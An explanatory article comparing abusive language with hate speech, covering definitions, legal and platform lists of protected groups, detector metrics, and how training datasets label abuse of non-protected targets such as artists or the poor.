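# Abusive Language and Hate Speech: Do Detection Models Trained on Protected-Group Labels Miss Other Abuse?

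## What is the difference between abusive language and hate speech?

Abusive language is hostile, insulting, demeaning or threatening language, whoever the target is. Hate speech is the narrower category of abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as religion, race or disability, that a law, policy or dataset lists as protected. Social media companies and researchers use software to find both kinds of text because there is far more text than people could read. Most of this software learns from examples that people have labelled by hand, so what it detects depends on which category the labels describe.

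Take three sentences of the same form:

- "I really can't stand Muslims."
- "I really can't stand artists."
- "I really can't stand cauliflower."

The sentences have the same grammar and strength of feeling. Only the target differs, and the label changes with it. The sentence about Muslims is hate speech under almost any definition, since practically every list of protected characteristics includes religion. The sentence about artists is hostile to a whole group of people, but the usual lists leave out professions, so most definitions class it as abuse rather than hate speech. The cauliflower sentence comes from *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short cases that test the weak points of hate speech detectors. *HateCheck* labels both that sentence and "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful.

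### Abusive, offensive, toxic, hateful

Researchers use several terms for abusive language and hate speech, but not consistently. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) compared dictionary entries with earlier research definitions to separate "abusive" from "offensive". Definitions of abusive language often include words like "insulting" and "hurtful", which suggest that the speaker means to hurt someone. Definitions of offensive language focus on vocabulary, especially profanity, and on how the reader feels. The paper cites a tweet that annotators had marked as offensive, which praises a woman's looks using "damn" and an abbreviated swear word. Some readers may dislike the tweet, but it does not attack anyone.

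The term "toxic" is mostly associated with Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) describes Perspective's toxicity score as a measure of how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. This definition doesn't specify a target, so an insult to a profession can count as toxic just as an insult to a religion can.

Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, treat offensive language as the broadest category, abusive language as narrower because it implies intent, and hate speech as a subset of both. They add that a personal attack need not concern the victim's identity. Dataset labels are less consistent. Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, reviewed the labelling schemes of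 18 datasets and found some that contradict each other. In one, "hate speech" covers only threats and incitement to violence, while humiliation, discrimination and insults count as "offensive language". In others, all of these count as hate speech. A label's name is therefore weak evidence of what it covers, and comparing two detectors requires reading the definitions behind their labels.

It is also unclear whether the cauliflower sentence is abuse at all. Röttger and colleagues speak of abuse "targeted at objects", while Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues count only language directed at individuals or groups, partly to leave room for harsh criticism of ideas. The broader usage helps with testing because it separates hostile wording from any human victim. But few moderators would want to remove a complaint about vegetables, so the artists example is a better test of whether a detector misses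 something that matters.

### Two conditions, and both must hold

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse that attacks a protected group, or attacks people because they belong to one. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, uses this definition almost unchanged in its instructions to language models.

The definition contains two conditions:

1. The text abuses a target.
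2. The target is a protected group, or a person whom the speaker attacks for belonging to one.

*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies of the United Nations, the Council of Europe, Meta, YouTube and others. The policies differ greatly in wording and in their threshold for action, but the combination of a protected target and hostile content recurs throughout. According to the paper, a text without a protected target may be abusive or offensive and still not be hate speech.

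| | The text is abusive | The text is not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **A protected group is the target** | "I hate immigrants." Hate speech. | "I love immigrants." Neither. |
| **No protected group is the target** | "Artists are parasites to our society." Abuse, but not hate speech. | "The bus was late again." Neither. |

Hate speech is a subset of abusive language because its definition adds the condition that the abuse targets a protected group. Insults to a profession, a political camp or an opponent in a private quarrel are abusive but do not meet that condition.

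A text is hate speech only if it abuses a protected group, or abuses someone as a member of one. The invented sentence "I had dinner with two Muslim friends and the cauliflower was vile" mentions a protected group and contains hostile language, but the hostility is aimed at the cauliflower. Checking separately for abuse and for a mention of a protected group would wrongly label it hate speech. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) avoids this error by splitting the HateCheck definition into a question about targeting and a question about abuse, and counting a text as hateful only if both answers are "yes" for the same target. The paper also specifies that mentioning an identity is not enough, and that objects, professions and unrelated personal attacks do not qualify.

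The speaker's stance matters too. "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" contains the elements of hate speech, but the speaker is objecting to abuse, so the sentence does not meet the first condition.

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, object to including "protected group" in the definition because it defines one contested term by another, whose content varies with culture, law and people's sensitivities. They instead require the speaker's hostility to stem from inherent characteristics that people attribute to a group and that its members share. The complaint about circularity is fair, but their definition still combines offensive language with an attacked attribute, and people can now dispute what counts as "inherent". The change does not affect whether abuse of artists or cauliflower counts as hate speech.

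Widening the list of characteristics has a larger effect. *Explain the Flag* (2026) includes occupation, political affiliation and physical appearance among the identities that hate speech can attack, so the sentence about artists would probably count as hate speech under its definition. Such changes keep the two conditions but move the line between the rows of the table. They therefore change how much abuse has a non-protected target, which can be an object, an individual attacked for other reasons, or a group outside the list.

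### Insulting a person who happens to belong to a protected group

Under this definition, an attack on a person is hate speech only if it targets them because they belong to a protected group. The victim's membership alone is not enough, because nearly everyone belongs to some protected group, by sex, religion or nationality if nothing else, and nearly every insult to a person would then be hate speech. For example, "You make me sick", sent to an immigrant after an argument about parking, is abuse of an individual. "You immigrants make me sick" is hate speech because it gives group membership as the reason for the disgust. HateCheck contains both patterns and labels them accordingly.

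A detector has only the text, which may not show the speaker's reason for the abuse. The person who typed "You make me sick" may well have been thinking about immigrants. Girón and colleagues note that intent is rarely visible, so practical definitions rely on how a reasonable reader would understand the words. Even careful human annotators will therefore mistake some hateful abuse for ordinary insults unless the surrounding conversation reveals the motive.

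Some phrasing falls between the two patterns because it names a person and a group at once. HateCheck labels "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that the language model Hy4 Preview did not flag this sentence, although it flagged the same wording for every other protected group tested. Model-generated explanations for such verdicts treat the remark as a private matter. One describes "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". Under the working definition, this explanation undermines the verdict, because if the dislike is based on gender, then group membership is the reason for the attack. The second condition therefore holds even though there is only one victim. One could reply that "women like you" picks out a type of woman, whose offence might be her manners. HateCheck's label assumes the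 other reading, which seems more natural because the speaker chose to mention her sex.

### Directed or generalised, explicit or implicit

Whether a text attacks one person or many is a separate matter from whether the target is protected, and the two are easy to confuse. The best-known attempt to map the field, by Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, sorts abusive language by two questions:

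- Is the language directed at a specific individual or entity, or at a generalised group?
- Is the abuse explicit or implicit?

Directed abuse names someone, tags a username or uses a pronoun such as "you". Generalised abuse attacks a whole category of people. Explicit abuse is plain from the words. Implicit abuse hides behind sarcasm, ambiguous terms or code words, and the reader needs context to see it. Crossing the answers gives four cells, and each of them can hold both protected and non-protected targets:

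| Cell | Non-protected target | Protected target |
|---|---|---|
| Directed, explicit | "You make me sick." | "I really can't stand women like you." |
| Directed, implicit | "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!" (sarcastic) | "You speak very well for an immigrant." |
| Generalised, explicit | "Artists are parasites to our society." | "Immigrants are a pest." |
| Generalised, implicit | "Artists know all about a hard day's work." (sarcastic) | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

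The remarks about speaking well and about a hard day's work are invented; the others come from HateCheck's cases and templates or from the examples Waseem and colleagues collected.

The typology leaves out protected status because Waseem and colleagues wanted properties that all abuse-detection tasks share and that affect how to annotate and model them. In 2017, researchers on cyberbullying, trolling, personal attacks and hate speech were working in parallel under different names, and some messages that one dataset labelled hate speech were labelled only derogatory or offensive in others. Detecting names and pronouns helps identify directed abuse, and a word list can catch some explicit abuse. Annotators also seem to agree more when there is an identifiable victim. Waseem and colleagues cite 93% agreement in one cyberbullying study, against kappa values of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment,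 offensive language and hate speech. The comparison is rough because kappa, unlike a plain percentage, corrects for chance agreement.

Waseem and colleagues' typology does not require a list of protected characteristics. Its examples of generalised targets are people of a certain ethnicity or sexual orientation, and Waseem and colleagues observe that generalised abuse online mostly falls on racial, religious and sexual minorities. That observation is about frequency and does not limit the category, so artists are a generalised target as much as immigrants are.

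ElSherief and colleagues show the independence of the two questions from the other side. They took the directed/generalised distinction and applied it inside hate speech alone, to 29,086 directed and 2,543 generalised tweets. To do so they had to add a clause to the definition of generalised abuse, namely that the people under attack share a protected characteristic. Directed hate turned out to be angrier and more informal, while religious targets and words of killing and quantity dominated generalised hate. (The lopsided totals reflect the search method, which for most of the directed tweets demanded a username and a second-person pronoun, and so reveal little about how common each type is.)

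*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) classifies abuse by the kind of target in a dataset of about 25,000 Reddit entries. It separates identity-directed, person-directed and affiliation-directed abuse, where an affiliation is a more or less voluntary tie to a collective, such as a party, a trade union or an occupation. Doctors are one of the paper's examples, so an insult to doctors counts as affiliation-directed abuse rather than an attack on identity. Vidgen and colleagues note that earlier taxonomies generally excluded affiliation-directed abuse.

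### How a classifier learns, and how researchers count its mistakes

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. To build one, researchers first choose a label set, which lists and defines the categories annotators may assign. Annotators then label thousands of texts. Researchers usually start with a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, such as Google's BERT. The model converts each text into a list of numbers, from which a small final layer calculates a probability for each label. Training, called fine-tuning at this stage, adjusts the model so that the annotators' label gets a higher probability. Girón and colleagues, for instance, went through their training texts at most five times and stopped sooner if results on a separate validation set no longer improved.

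Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two Twitter datasets. In the smaller one, annotators had labeled each of 24,783 tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. Röttger and colleagues kept the "hateful" label and merged the other two into "non-hateful", so tweets that annotators had called offensive became training examples of "non-hateful". This produced a hate-trained classifier, a model that separates hate speech from everything else, including other abuse. Merging "offensive" with "hateful" instead would have produced an abuse-trained classifier from the same tweets and model.

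Large language models can label text without being trained on labeled examples. A user writes the definition into the prompt and asks for a label, as in *SEAHateCheck*. Mistakes are counted the same way as for trained models.

Suppose a site has 100 comments. Ten are hate speech, 20 are abuse of targets that aren't protected groups, such as professions, and 70 are harmless. A detector flags eight of the hateful comments, three of the other abusive ones and one harmless one. How well did it do?

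A false positive is a text that the detector wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it wrongly leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged texts that deserved it. Recall is the share of the wanted texts that the detector flags, and the miss rate is the remainder. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the wanted class and the F1 for everything else. Each of these depends on what the detector is supposed to find:

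| | Task: find hate speech | Task: find abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Texts to find | 10 | 30 |
| Rightly flagged | 8 | 11 |
| False positives | 4 | 1 |
| False negatives | 2 | 19 |
| Precision | 8/12 = 67% | 11/12 = 92% |
| Recall | 8/10 = 80% | 11/30 = 37% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 63% |
| F1, wanted class | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| F1, everything else | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The 12 flags are the same in both columns. The columns differ in how they count the 20 abusive comments without a protected target. If "Artists are parasites to our society" is one of the 17 that the detector did not flag, that result is correct for a hate detector, and HateCheck scores it as correct, but it is a miss for an abuse detector. The three that the detector did flag are false positives for hate and true positives for abuse.

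Macro-F1 is popular in this field because hate speech is rare in most datasets. In the smaller Twitter set that Röttger and colleagues used, 5.8% of the tweets were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 94.2% of the time. But its F1 on the hateful class would be zero, and its macro-F1 would be about 48.5 out of 100. The fine-tuned BERT reached 70.8, which is better but still leaves many errors. Caselli and colleagues report that the best system in a 2019 competition on offensive tweets had a precision of 0.758 and a recall of 0.745 on the offensive class, and 0.902 and 0.908 on the rest. These give F1 scores of about 0.75 and 0.91, which average to the published macro-F1 of 0.828.

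Most classifiers flag a text when its probability passes a threshold, and an operator who lowers the threshold will usually catch more of the target texts but also get more false alarms. Melis and colleagues distinguish moderation that aims for high recall, so that little hate speech gets through, from moderation that aims for high precision, so that few harmless posts are removed. Whether the sentence about artists counts as a target text depends on how the task is defined, not on the threshold.

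A detector that makes no mistakes on one category can still score poorly on the other. Suppose 30 comments are abusive and ten of them are hate speech. A perfect hate speech detector flags only those ten, so its recall for abuse is 10/30, or 33%. A perfect abuse detector flags all 30, so its precision for hate speech is also 33%. In general, both figures equal the share of abuse that is hate speech, which depends on the platform, the list of protected groups and how the researchers gathered their texts.

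## Which targets count as protected, and who decides?

Röttger and colleagues took HateCheck's list of protected groups from anti-discrimination law. They cite the UK's Equality Act, the US Civil Rights Act and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and describe their list as a broad reflection of international legal consensus. The three laws agree on race, religion and sex but disagree on much of the rest. Technology companies have written their own lists, which match none of the three.

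### The legal lists and the UN definition

The UK's *Equality Act 2010* has nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. Race includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Belief includes any philosophical belief, or the lack of one. The protection is mostly symmetrical, covering men as well as women and heterosexual people as well as gay people. Disability is an exception, since someone without a disability cannot complain merely because disabled people get better treatment. A 2013 amendment obliges ministers to make caste an aspect of race, but the definition of race still doesn't mention it.

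The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers five grounds: race, color, religion, sex and national origin (National Archives, *Civil Rights Act of 1964*). The Congressional Research Service's *The Civil Rights Act of 1964* describes the law as mainly a response to racial segregation and discrimination, which partly explains why the list is short. Congress dealt with age and disability in later statutes. The employment section forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" one of the five characteristics (University of Oregon, *CRA 1964 Title VII*, 2021). HateCheck's definition of hate speech also depends on whether people are targeted because of a protected characteristic.

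The EU Charter's list is longer and open-ended. *Article 21*, as published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race or religion. Its other examples include age, disability, language, birth, property, social origin and "political or any other opinion". A separate paragraph covers nationality, but only within the scope of the EU treaties.

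The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that is explicitly not a legal one. It defines hate speech as communication that attacks or demeans people because of their race, colour, descent, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender "or other identity factor". The UN's explanation adds economic or social origin, language, health status, disability and sexual orientation, "among many others". It excludes communication about states, their symbols and public officials, and about religious leaders or tenets of faith.

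| | Age | Class | Immigration status | Political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equality Act 2010** | Yes | No | No, though nationality counts as race | No, though philosophical belief counts |
| **Civil Rights Act 1964** | No | No | No, though national origin counts | No |
| **EU Charter** | Yes | Yes, through social origin, property and birth | Not named | Yes |
| **UN working definition** | Not named | Yes, through economic or social origin | Not named, though nationality and descent are | Not named |

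"Not named" leaves room for argument in the bottom two rows because both lists are open. The top two are closed.

Only the UN's text is about speech. The three laws prohibit discrimination, in employment and public services for example, so leaving a group off their lists does not mean that a legislature considers abuse of that group harmless. The omission takes on that meaning only when researchers copy the list into a definition of hate speech. Researchers also choose which characteristics to copy. HateCheck's list includes age, pregnancy and familial status but leaves out political opinion, property and social origin, which appear in the Charter.

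Lists vary by country for the same reason. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, note that software supporting law enforcement in Belgium would have to include groups defined by language, while Dutch law would not require it. They conclude that developers should choose the list to suit the task. In *SEAHateCheck*, for example, two local experts per country, with backgrounds in sociology and linguistics, consulted national legislation and proposed categories. Religion, ethnicity and gender are listed for all six countries. Age is listed only for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, people living with HIV only for the Philippines and Vietnam, and "vulnerable workers" only for Thailand. The paper's text lists disability for all six, but its table omits it for Indonesia.

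### Company policies and the Online Safety Act

Meta decides which targets count as protected on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its *Hateful conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people on the basis of ten characteristics: race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. Age is protected only when a post mentions it together with one of the ten, and occupation gets "some protections" on the same terms. An insult to Muslim doctors can therefore break the policy when the same insult to doctors in general does not.

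The policy has two tiers of severity. Tier 1 covers dehumanising comparisons, accusations of serious crime or immorality, hopes that people will die or fall ill, and slurs. Tier 2 covers insults to character or intelligence, targeted cursing and calls for exclusion. The policy protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from Tier 1 attacks only.

Meta can also change what counts as an attack without changing the list of groups. Meta (2025) dates an update of the policy to January 2025, and the policy's change log shows that an older version listed "I hate" and "I can't stand" as examples of forbidden contempt. The current examples include only expressions suggesting that the target causes sickness, such as "make me vomit". The policy's introduction still mentions contempt and disgust, so it is hard to tell whether "I really can't stand Muslims" breaks the rule today. HateCheck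 treats such sentences as the plainest form of hate speech.

Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy protects individuals according to their age and public exposure instead of their protected characteristics. It protects everyone from some attacks, such as calls for their suicide. It also protects private adults and people known only for their journalism or activism from comparisons to vermin or rubbish. Private adults can have insults to their character removed too, but they must report these themselves. Children get the most protection. National politicians and people with over a million followers get the least, because Meta wants to allow criticism of them.

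Meta has a rule against abuse of protected groups and a rule against abuse of individuals, but none against ordinary abuse of other groups. "Artists are parasites to our society" mentions no protected characteristic and singles out no individual, so neither policy, as worded, covers it. Serious threats fall under a third policy, on violence.

OpenAI has filled the same gap in the documentation of its moderation service, which scores texts so that developers can filter them. Its "hate" category lists eight protected characteristics: race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, gender, sexual orientation and disability status. Its "harassment" category covers harassing language towards any target, including hateful content about non-protected groups such as chess players. By these definitions, the artists sentence is harassment. Each category also has a version for threats. Developers who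 want to detect abuse in general, rather than only hate speech, would need to use the harassment score as well as the hate score.

UK law makes a similar split, though only for children. The *Online Safety Act 2023* uses six characteristics: race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender reassignment. It omits age, pregnancy, marriage and philosophical belief, which the Equality Act protects. For children, section 62 lists abuse that targets one of the six characteristics and, as a separate kind of harmful content, bullying. Bullying content targets a person, whatever their characteristics, and may convey a serious threat, be humiliating or degrading, or form part of a campaign of mistreatment. For adults, section 16 defines the content that users must be able to limit in their own feeds. It uses the same six characteristics but has no bullying category.

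Even a statutory list leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. The Act requires Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to publish examples of what it considers harmful to children and what it doesn't. Ofcom does this in its *guidance on content harmful to children*.

### The same sentence under different lists

The table below shows how "Immigrants are cowards", and the same sentence about four other groups, would be labelled. The first three columns give the label annotators would reach if their dataset borrowed that column's list. The last two apply the companies' own rules as written.

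| "… are cowards." | Equality Act | EU Charter | UN definition | Meta's hateful conduct policy | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immigrants** | Unclear | Unclear | Probably hate speech | Not covered | Hate or harassment |
| **Poor people** | Abuse only | Hate speech | Probably hate speech | Not covered | Harassment |
| **Police officers** | Abuse only | Probably abuse only | Abuse only | Not covered | Harassment |
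| **Journalists** | Abuse only | Probably abuse only | Probably abuse only | Not covered | Harassment |
| **Supporters of a party** | Probably abuse only | Hate speech | Unclear | Not covered | Harassment |

**Immigrants** overlap with groups defined by nationality, race and ethnicity but are distinct from them. HateCheck puts them under national origin. The UK Supreme Court read the law more narrowly in *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), holding that employers who exploited migrant domestic workers because of their insecure immigration status had not discriminated by nationality. Meta's policy protects immigrants from some insults but not others. Meta would probably remove "Immigrants are parasites" as a Tier 1 dehumanising comparison, but the policy doesn't protect immigrants from "Immigrants are cowards", which is a Tier 2 attack on character. In one experiment, a language model stopped counting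 immigrants as protected because a definition left them out.

**Poor people** are absent from most of the lists. The UN's phrase "economic or social origin" comes close, but strictly it describes people's background, and someone who recently lost a job and a home may have grown up well off. The Charter's "property" fits better. Caste, which Meta and OpenAI both list, often goes with poverty but is set at birth.

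The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word "aporophobia" for hostility to the poor. Kiritchenko, Curto Rex and colleagues (2023), in *Aporophobia*, looked for it on social media and found that it was common. They argue that research on toxic language has mostly ignored it and that existing datasets and models are inadequate for dealing with it. They also argue that the stigma not only hurts individuals but makes policies to reduce poverty harder to pass. In the table, this abuse usually falls in the right-hand columns as "not covered" or "harassment", so whether a detector finds it depends on whether it is used to look for more than hate speech.

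**Police officers** are an especially awkward occupational group because they exercise state power. The UN's exclusion of public officials seems to cover them. Meta would consider an insult to female police officers but not one to the police. An individual officer who is not in the news could report an insult under the bullying rules, like any other private adult. *Explain the Flag* includes occupation in its definition of hate speech, so the sentence about police officers would count.

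**Journalists** are also an occupational group, so "Journalists are cowards" gets the same treatment. But Meta has given individual journalists specific protection. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Facebook would begin to count journalists and activists as "involuntary" public figures because their work had put them in the public eye. The current bullying policy still gives people known mainly for their journalism more protection than celebrities, but less than private individuals. Users may not compare such a journalist to vermin, but they may call the same person a coward, because the policy removes insults to an adult's character only if the adult is a private individual.

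**Supporters of a party** are covered by the Charter, which lists political opinion. The Equality Act's "philosophical belief" might cover a worked-out political creed, but it is unlikely to cover voting for a party. Meta's policy doesn't mention political affiliation, but it does take account of proxies, which are words that people in a particular place use to stand for a protected characteristic. Where parties follow ethnic or religious lines, a party's name could become a proxy, and an attack on its voters would in effect be an attack on an ethnic or religious group. An annotator from another country would probably miss the connection.

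### Is abuse of a protected group a distinct wrong?

The best-known argument for treating hate speech as a separate category comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron distinguishes offence, or hurt feelings, from an attack on dignity, which is a person's standing as an ordinary member of society, entitled to be treated like anyone else. People with that standing rarely think about it when they walk into a shop or send their children to school, because they assume nobody will turn them away. Waldron calls this assurance a public good, like clean air, because it depends on what many people do. Hate speech damages it by signalling to its targets that they cannot count on equal treatment, and to people who share the speaker's views that they are not alone.

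*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, similarly defines hate speech as discrimination through language, which helps to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. It contrasts hate speech with the broader category of toxicity.

History makes such messages credible. A notice saying that a café doesn't serve Muslims or black customers recalls things that businesses and governments did, some within living memory, whereas a notice refusing chess players would look like a joke. Meta's definition of slurs reflects the same idea by tying them to past discrimination, oppression and violence.

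Critics reply that victims outside the list can suffer just as much. In 2007 a group of teenagers in Lancashire attacked and killed Sophie Lancaster, a young woman, for dressing as a goth, and six years later Greater Manchester Police began to record attacks on such subcultures as hate crimes. It is hard to explain to a family like hers why the motive belongs in a lesser category. The same is true, on a smaller scale, when classmates torment a child for being poor.

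Waldron's theory partly answers this. It isn't based on pain, so equal pain doesn't refute it, and a separate category for hate speech is compatible with strong rules against other abuse. UK law has both for children. But this answer depends on the strength of the other rules, and the adult provisions of the Online Safety Act and Meta's treatment of groups like artists show that there may be none. The theory also seems to support a longer list of protected groups than most institutions have adopted. Poor people do get turned away from shops, flats and schools, and public contempt for them makes this easier. If hate speech is wrong because it damages people's standing, poor people have a better claim to protection than some groups already on the list.

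A related objection is that the lists are arbitrary. They differ between countries, yet it would be odd if abusing a Flemish speaker were morally different in Belgium and the Netherlands. Defenders often look for a principle, such as protecting characteristics that people can't change or shouldn't have to. Religion meets only the second half of that test, and pregnancy is temporary. Poverty would pass the first half, since it is often harder to escape than a religion is to leave. A looser defence is that any rule has to draw a line somewhere, and an approximate list is better than none. That seems right, but it only justifies having a list and doesn't settle whether the poor should be on it.

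Open lists such as the UN's avoid the charge of arbitrariness but are harder to apply consistently. Khurana and colleagues argue that vague definitions leave annotators to fill in the gaps themselves, and that their disagreements then pass into the model. A closed list will produce more consistent labels, but annotators can agree almost perfectly while following a list that leaves out the people who most need protection.

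Another argument for keeping the list short is that people need to be free to attack some groups. Voters should be able to say harsh things about the police, bankers, journalists and the governing party, and labelling such remarks hate speech could lead a platform to remove them. This argument is weaker for the poor, who hold little power. It is also weaker where a government imprisons the opposition, because the opposition's supporters then look much more like a group whose standing is at risk. Meta's rules on mass harassment reflect this by giving extra protection to dissidents and to opposition figures in certain countries at election time.

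If power is what matters, it may also be a reason to take people off the list. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) describes the Dynamic dataset, which contains about 40,000 short texts. Annotators wrote most of them to try to fool a classifier that the researchers retrained after each round. The dataset's hate label excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Abuse of a white man for being Jewish or gay therefore still counts as hate, but "I hate men" does not, although sex is on every list discussed above and the Equality Act explicitly protects men.

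Khurana and colleagues set out three ways to handle dominant groups. A definition can exclude them, treat them like everyone else, or include them under stricter conditions, for example by counting calls for violence but not insults. In favour of excluding them, they note that hateful remarks do far more damage to people without power than to groups that can control the narrative. Dutch law, however, does not always distinguish dominant groups from others. Dominance also depends on place, so Khurana and colleagues tie it to where the model will operate. White people are a small minority in most of the world's countries. A rule that names them as a dominant group fits the societies it was written for, but a platform with users everywhere would be applying labels based on those societies' history to other countries as well.

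HateCheck's definition of hate speech covers sex, race and sexual orientation in general, but the seven protected groups in its test sentences are women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A classifier that ignored all abuse of men could still get a perfect score, so the test can't show whether a classifier has learned the general definition or only to protect those seven groups.

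## Where do training datasets put abuse that has no protected target?

Annotators must give every text in a dataset one of the available labels, including abuse with no protected target, such as "Artists are parasites to our society." Some dataset designers give such abuse its own class, some leave it among the harmless texts, and some put it in the same class as hate speech. This choice determines whether a classifier is trained to detect an insult to artists or to ignore it.

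### A class of its own

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, wanted to separate hate speech from other offensive language, which they thought earlier work had confused. They searched Twitter for words from Hatebase, a public list of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech, and found 33,458 users. From those users' 85.4 million tweets, they randomly drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and the tweet got the majority label. Of the 24,783 tweets in the public version, 1,430 (5.8%) are labelled hate speech, 19,190 (77.4%) offensive and 4,163 (16.8%) neither.

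The offensive class contains a good deal of abuse of women, a protected group, because the workers tended to call racist and homophobic words hateful but sexist words only offensive. It also contains rap lyrics and everyday swearing between friends, which may not be abuse at all. The definition of hate speech that the workers received refers to hatred of "a targeted group" and doesn't list any characteristics, so read literally it includes hatred of artists.

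Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, tested their labels before using them. Crowd workers sorted 300 tweets into normal, spam and inappropriate, and could then describe an inappropriate tweet as offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive or cyberbullying. The team sent 88 of the inappropriate tweets back to 10 to 20 workers each, and the workers disagreed about the label for most of them. Workers had used "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" for much the same tweets, so the team merged the three under "abusive". They dropped cyberbullying, which workers rarely chose and which involves repetition that a single tweet can't show. They kept "hateful" because it didn't correlate significantly with any other label. They attributed this partly to the label's clear description of the target groups.

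The definition of "hateful" in this dataset lists race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability and gender after the words "such as". An insult to artists should therefore count as abusive. But the definition of "abusive" mentions rude or hurtful language "using profanity", and the sentence about artists contains none, so a worker who read the definition literally might have labeled it normal. The same definition also covers profanity that only shows intense emotion, so a football fan swearing at the television would count as abusive.

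Founta and colleagues describe a dataset of 80,000 tweets, but the version they gave Röttger and colleagues has 99,996. In the larger version, 4,965 tweets (5.0%) are labeled hateful, 27,150 (27.2%) abusive, 14,030 spam and 53,851 normal.

HateXplain, which Binny Mathew and colleagues published in 2021, also has an "offensive" class between hate and normal. Its annotators labelled about 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, recorded which community a post targeted, and marked the words that justified their label.

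The Contextual Abuse Dataset divides abuse more finely, with separate classes for abuse aimed at identities, affiliations and persons. The artists sentence would fall under affiliations. Vidgen and colleagues used annotators with four weeks' training instead of crowd workers, and had them read whole Reddit conversations in order. Between a quarter and a third of the abuse labels depended on earlier messages. For example, "Go do it!" seems harmless unless the reader knows that it replies to somebody's wish to shoot people.

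### Left among the harmless texts

In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) looked only for racism and sexism. They searched Twitter for slurs and for terms that often accompany hate speech, including "immigrant" and "MKR", short for the Australian television show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They retrieved 136,052 tweets and annotated 16,914, labelling 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

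Their annotation guide has eleven criteria, most of which concern minorities, such as attacking one or trying to silence one. Nothing in the guide covers insults aimed at a profession, or at a person for other reasons, so these went into "neither" along with friendly tweets. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, left the class out of their tests for this reason. No label marks which of the 11,559 "neither" tweets are abusive, so anyone training an abuse detector on this dataset would have to read them all again. With Davidson's tweets, by contrast, a researcher can at least regroup the labels.

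HatEval, the dataset for a 2019 research competition, covers only hate speech against women and migrants. *HateBERT* (Caselli, Basile and colleagues, 2020) describes HatEval's English part as 13,000 tweets, half about each group. Annotators marked 5,417 of them (42%) as hateful. The label concerns hatred of the group in question, so an attack on disabled people would be labeled non-hateful, as would an insult to artists.

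Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that Chris Kennedy and colleagues described in 2020, uses a scale instead of classes, so it fits none of these arrangements. Annotators answer ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanises people, and a statistical model combines the answers into one score. An insult to artists would probably score somewhere in the middle, so whether it is grouped with the harmless comments depends on where a researcher sets the cutoff.

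### In the same class as hate speech

The Wikipedia toxicity data come from the pages where editors discuss articles. Ten crowd workers judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the conversation. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko count 15,362 toxic comments and 144,324 normal ones. A related set from the same research has 115,737 comments, 12% of them labelled as personal attacks, according to *A systematic review of Hate Speech automatic detection using Natural Language Processing* (2021). Neither set has labels for the target of the abuse, so researchers can train an abuse detector on them directly but can't use the labels to pick out hate speech.

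Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, did record targets. Their Offensive Language Identification Dataset, or OLID, contains 14,100 tweets labelled at three levels:

- whether the tweet is offensive;
- if so, whether it insults or threatens a target or merely contains swearing;
- if it has a target, whether that is an individual, a group, or something else, such as an organisation or an event.

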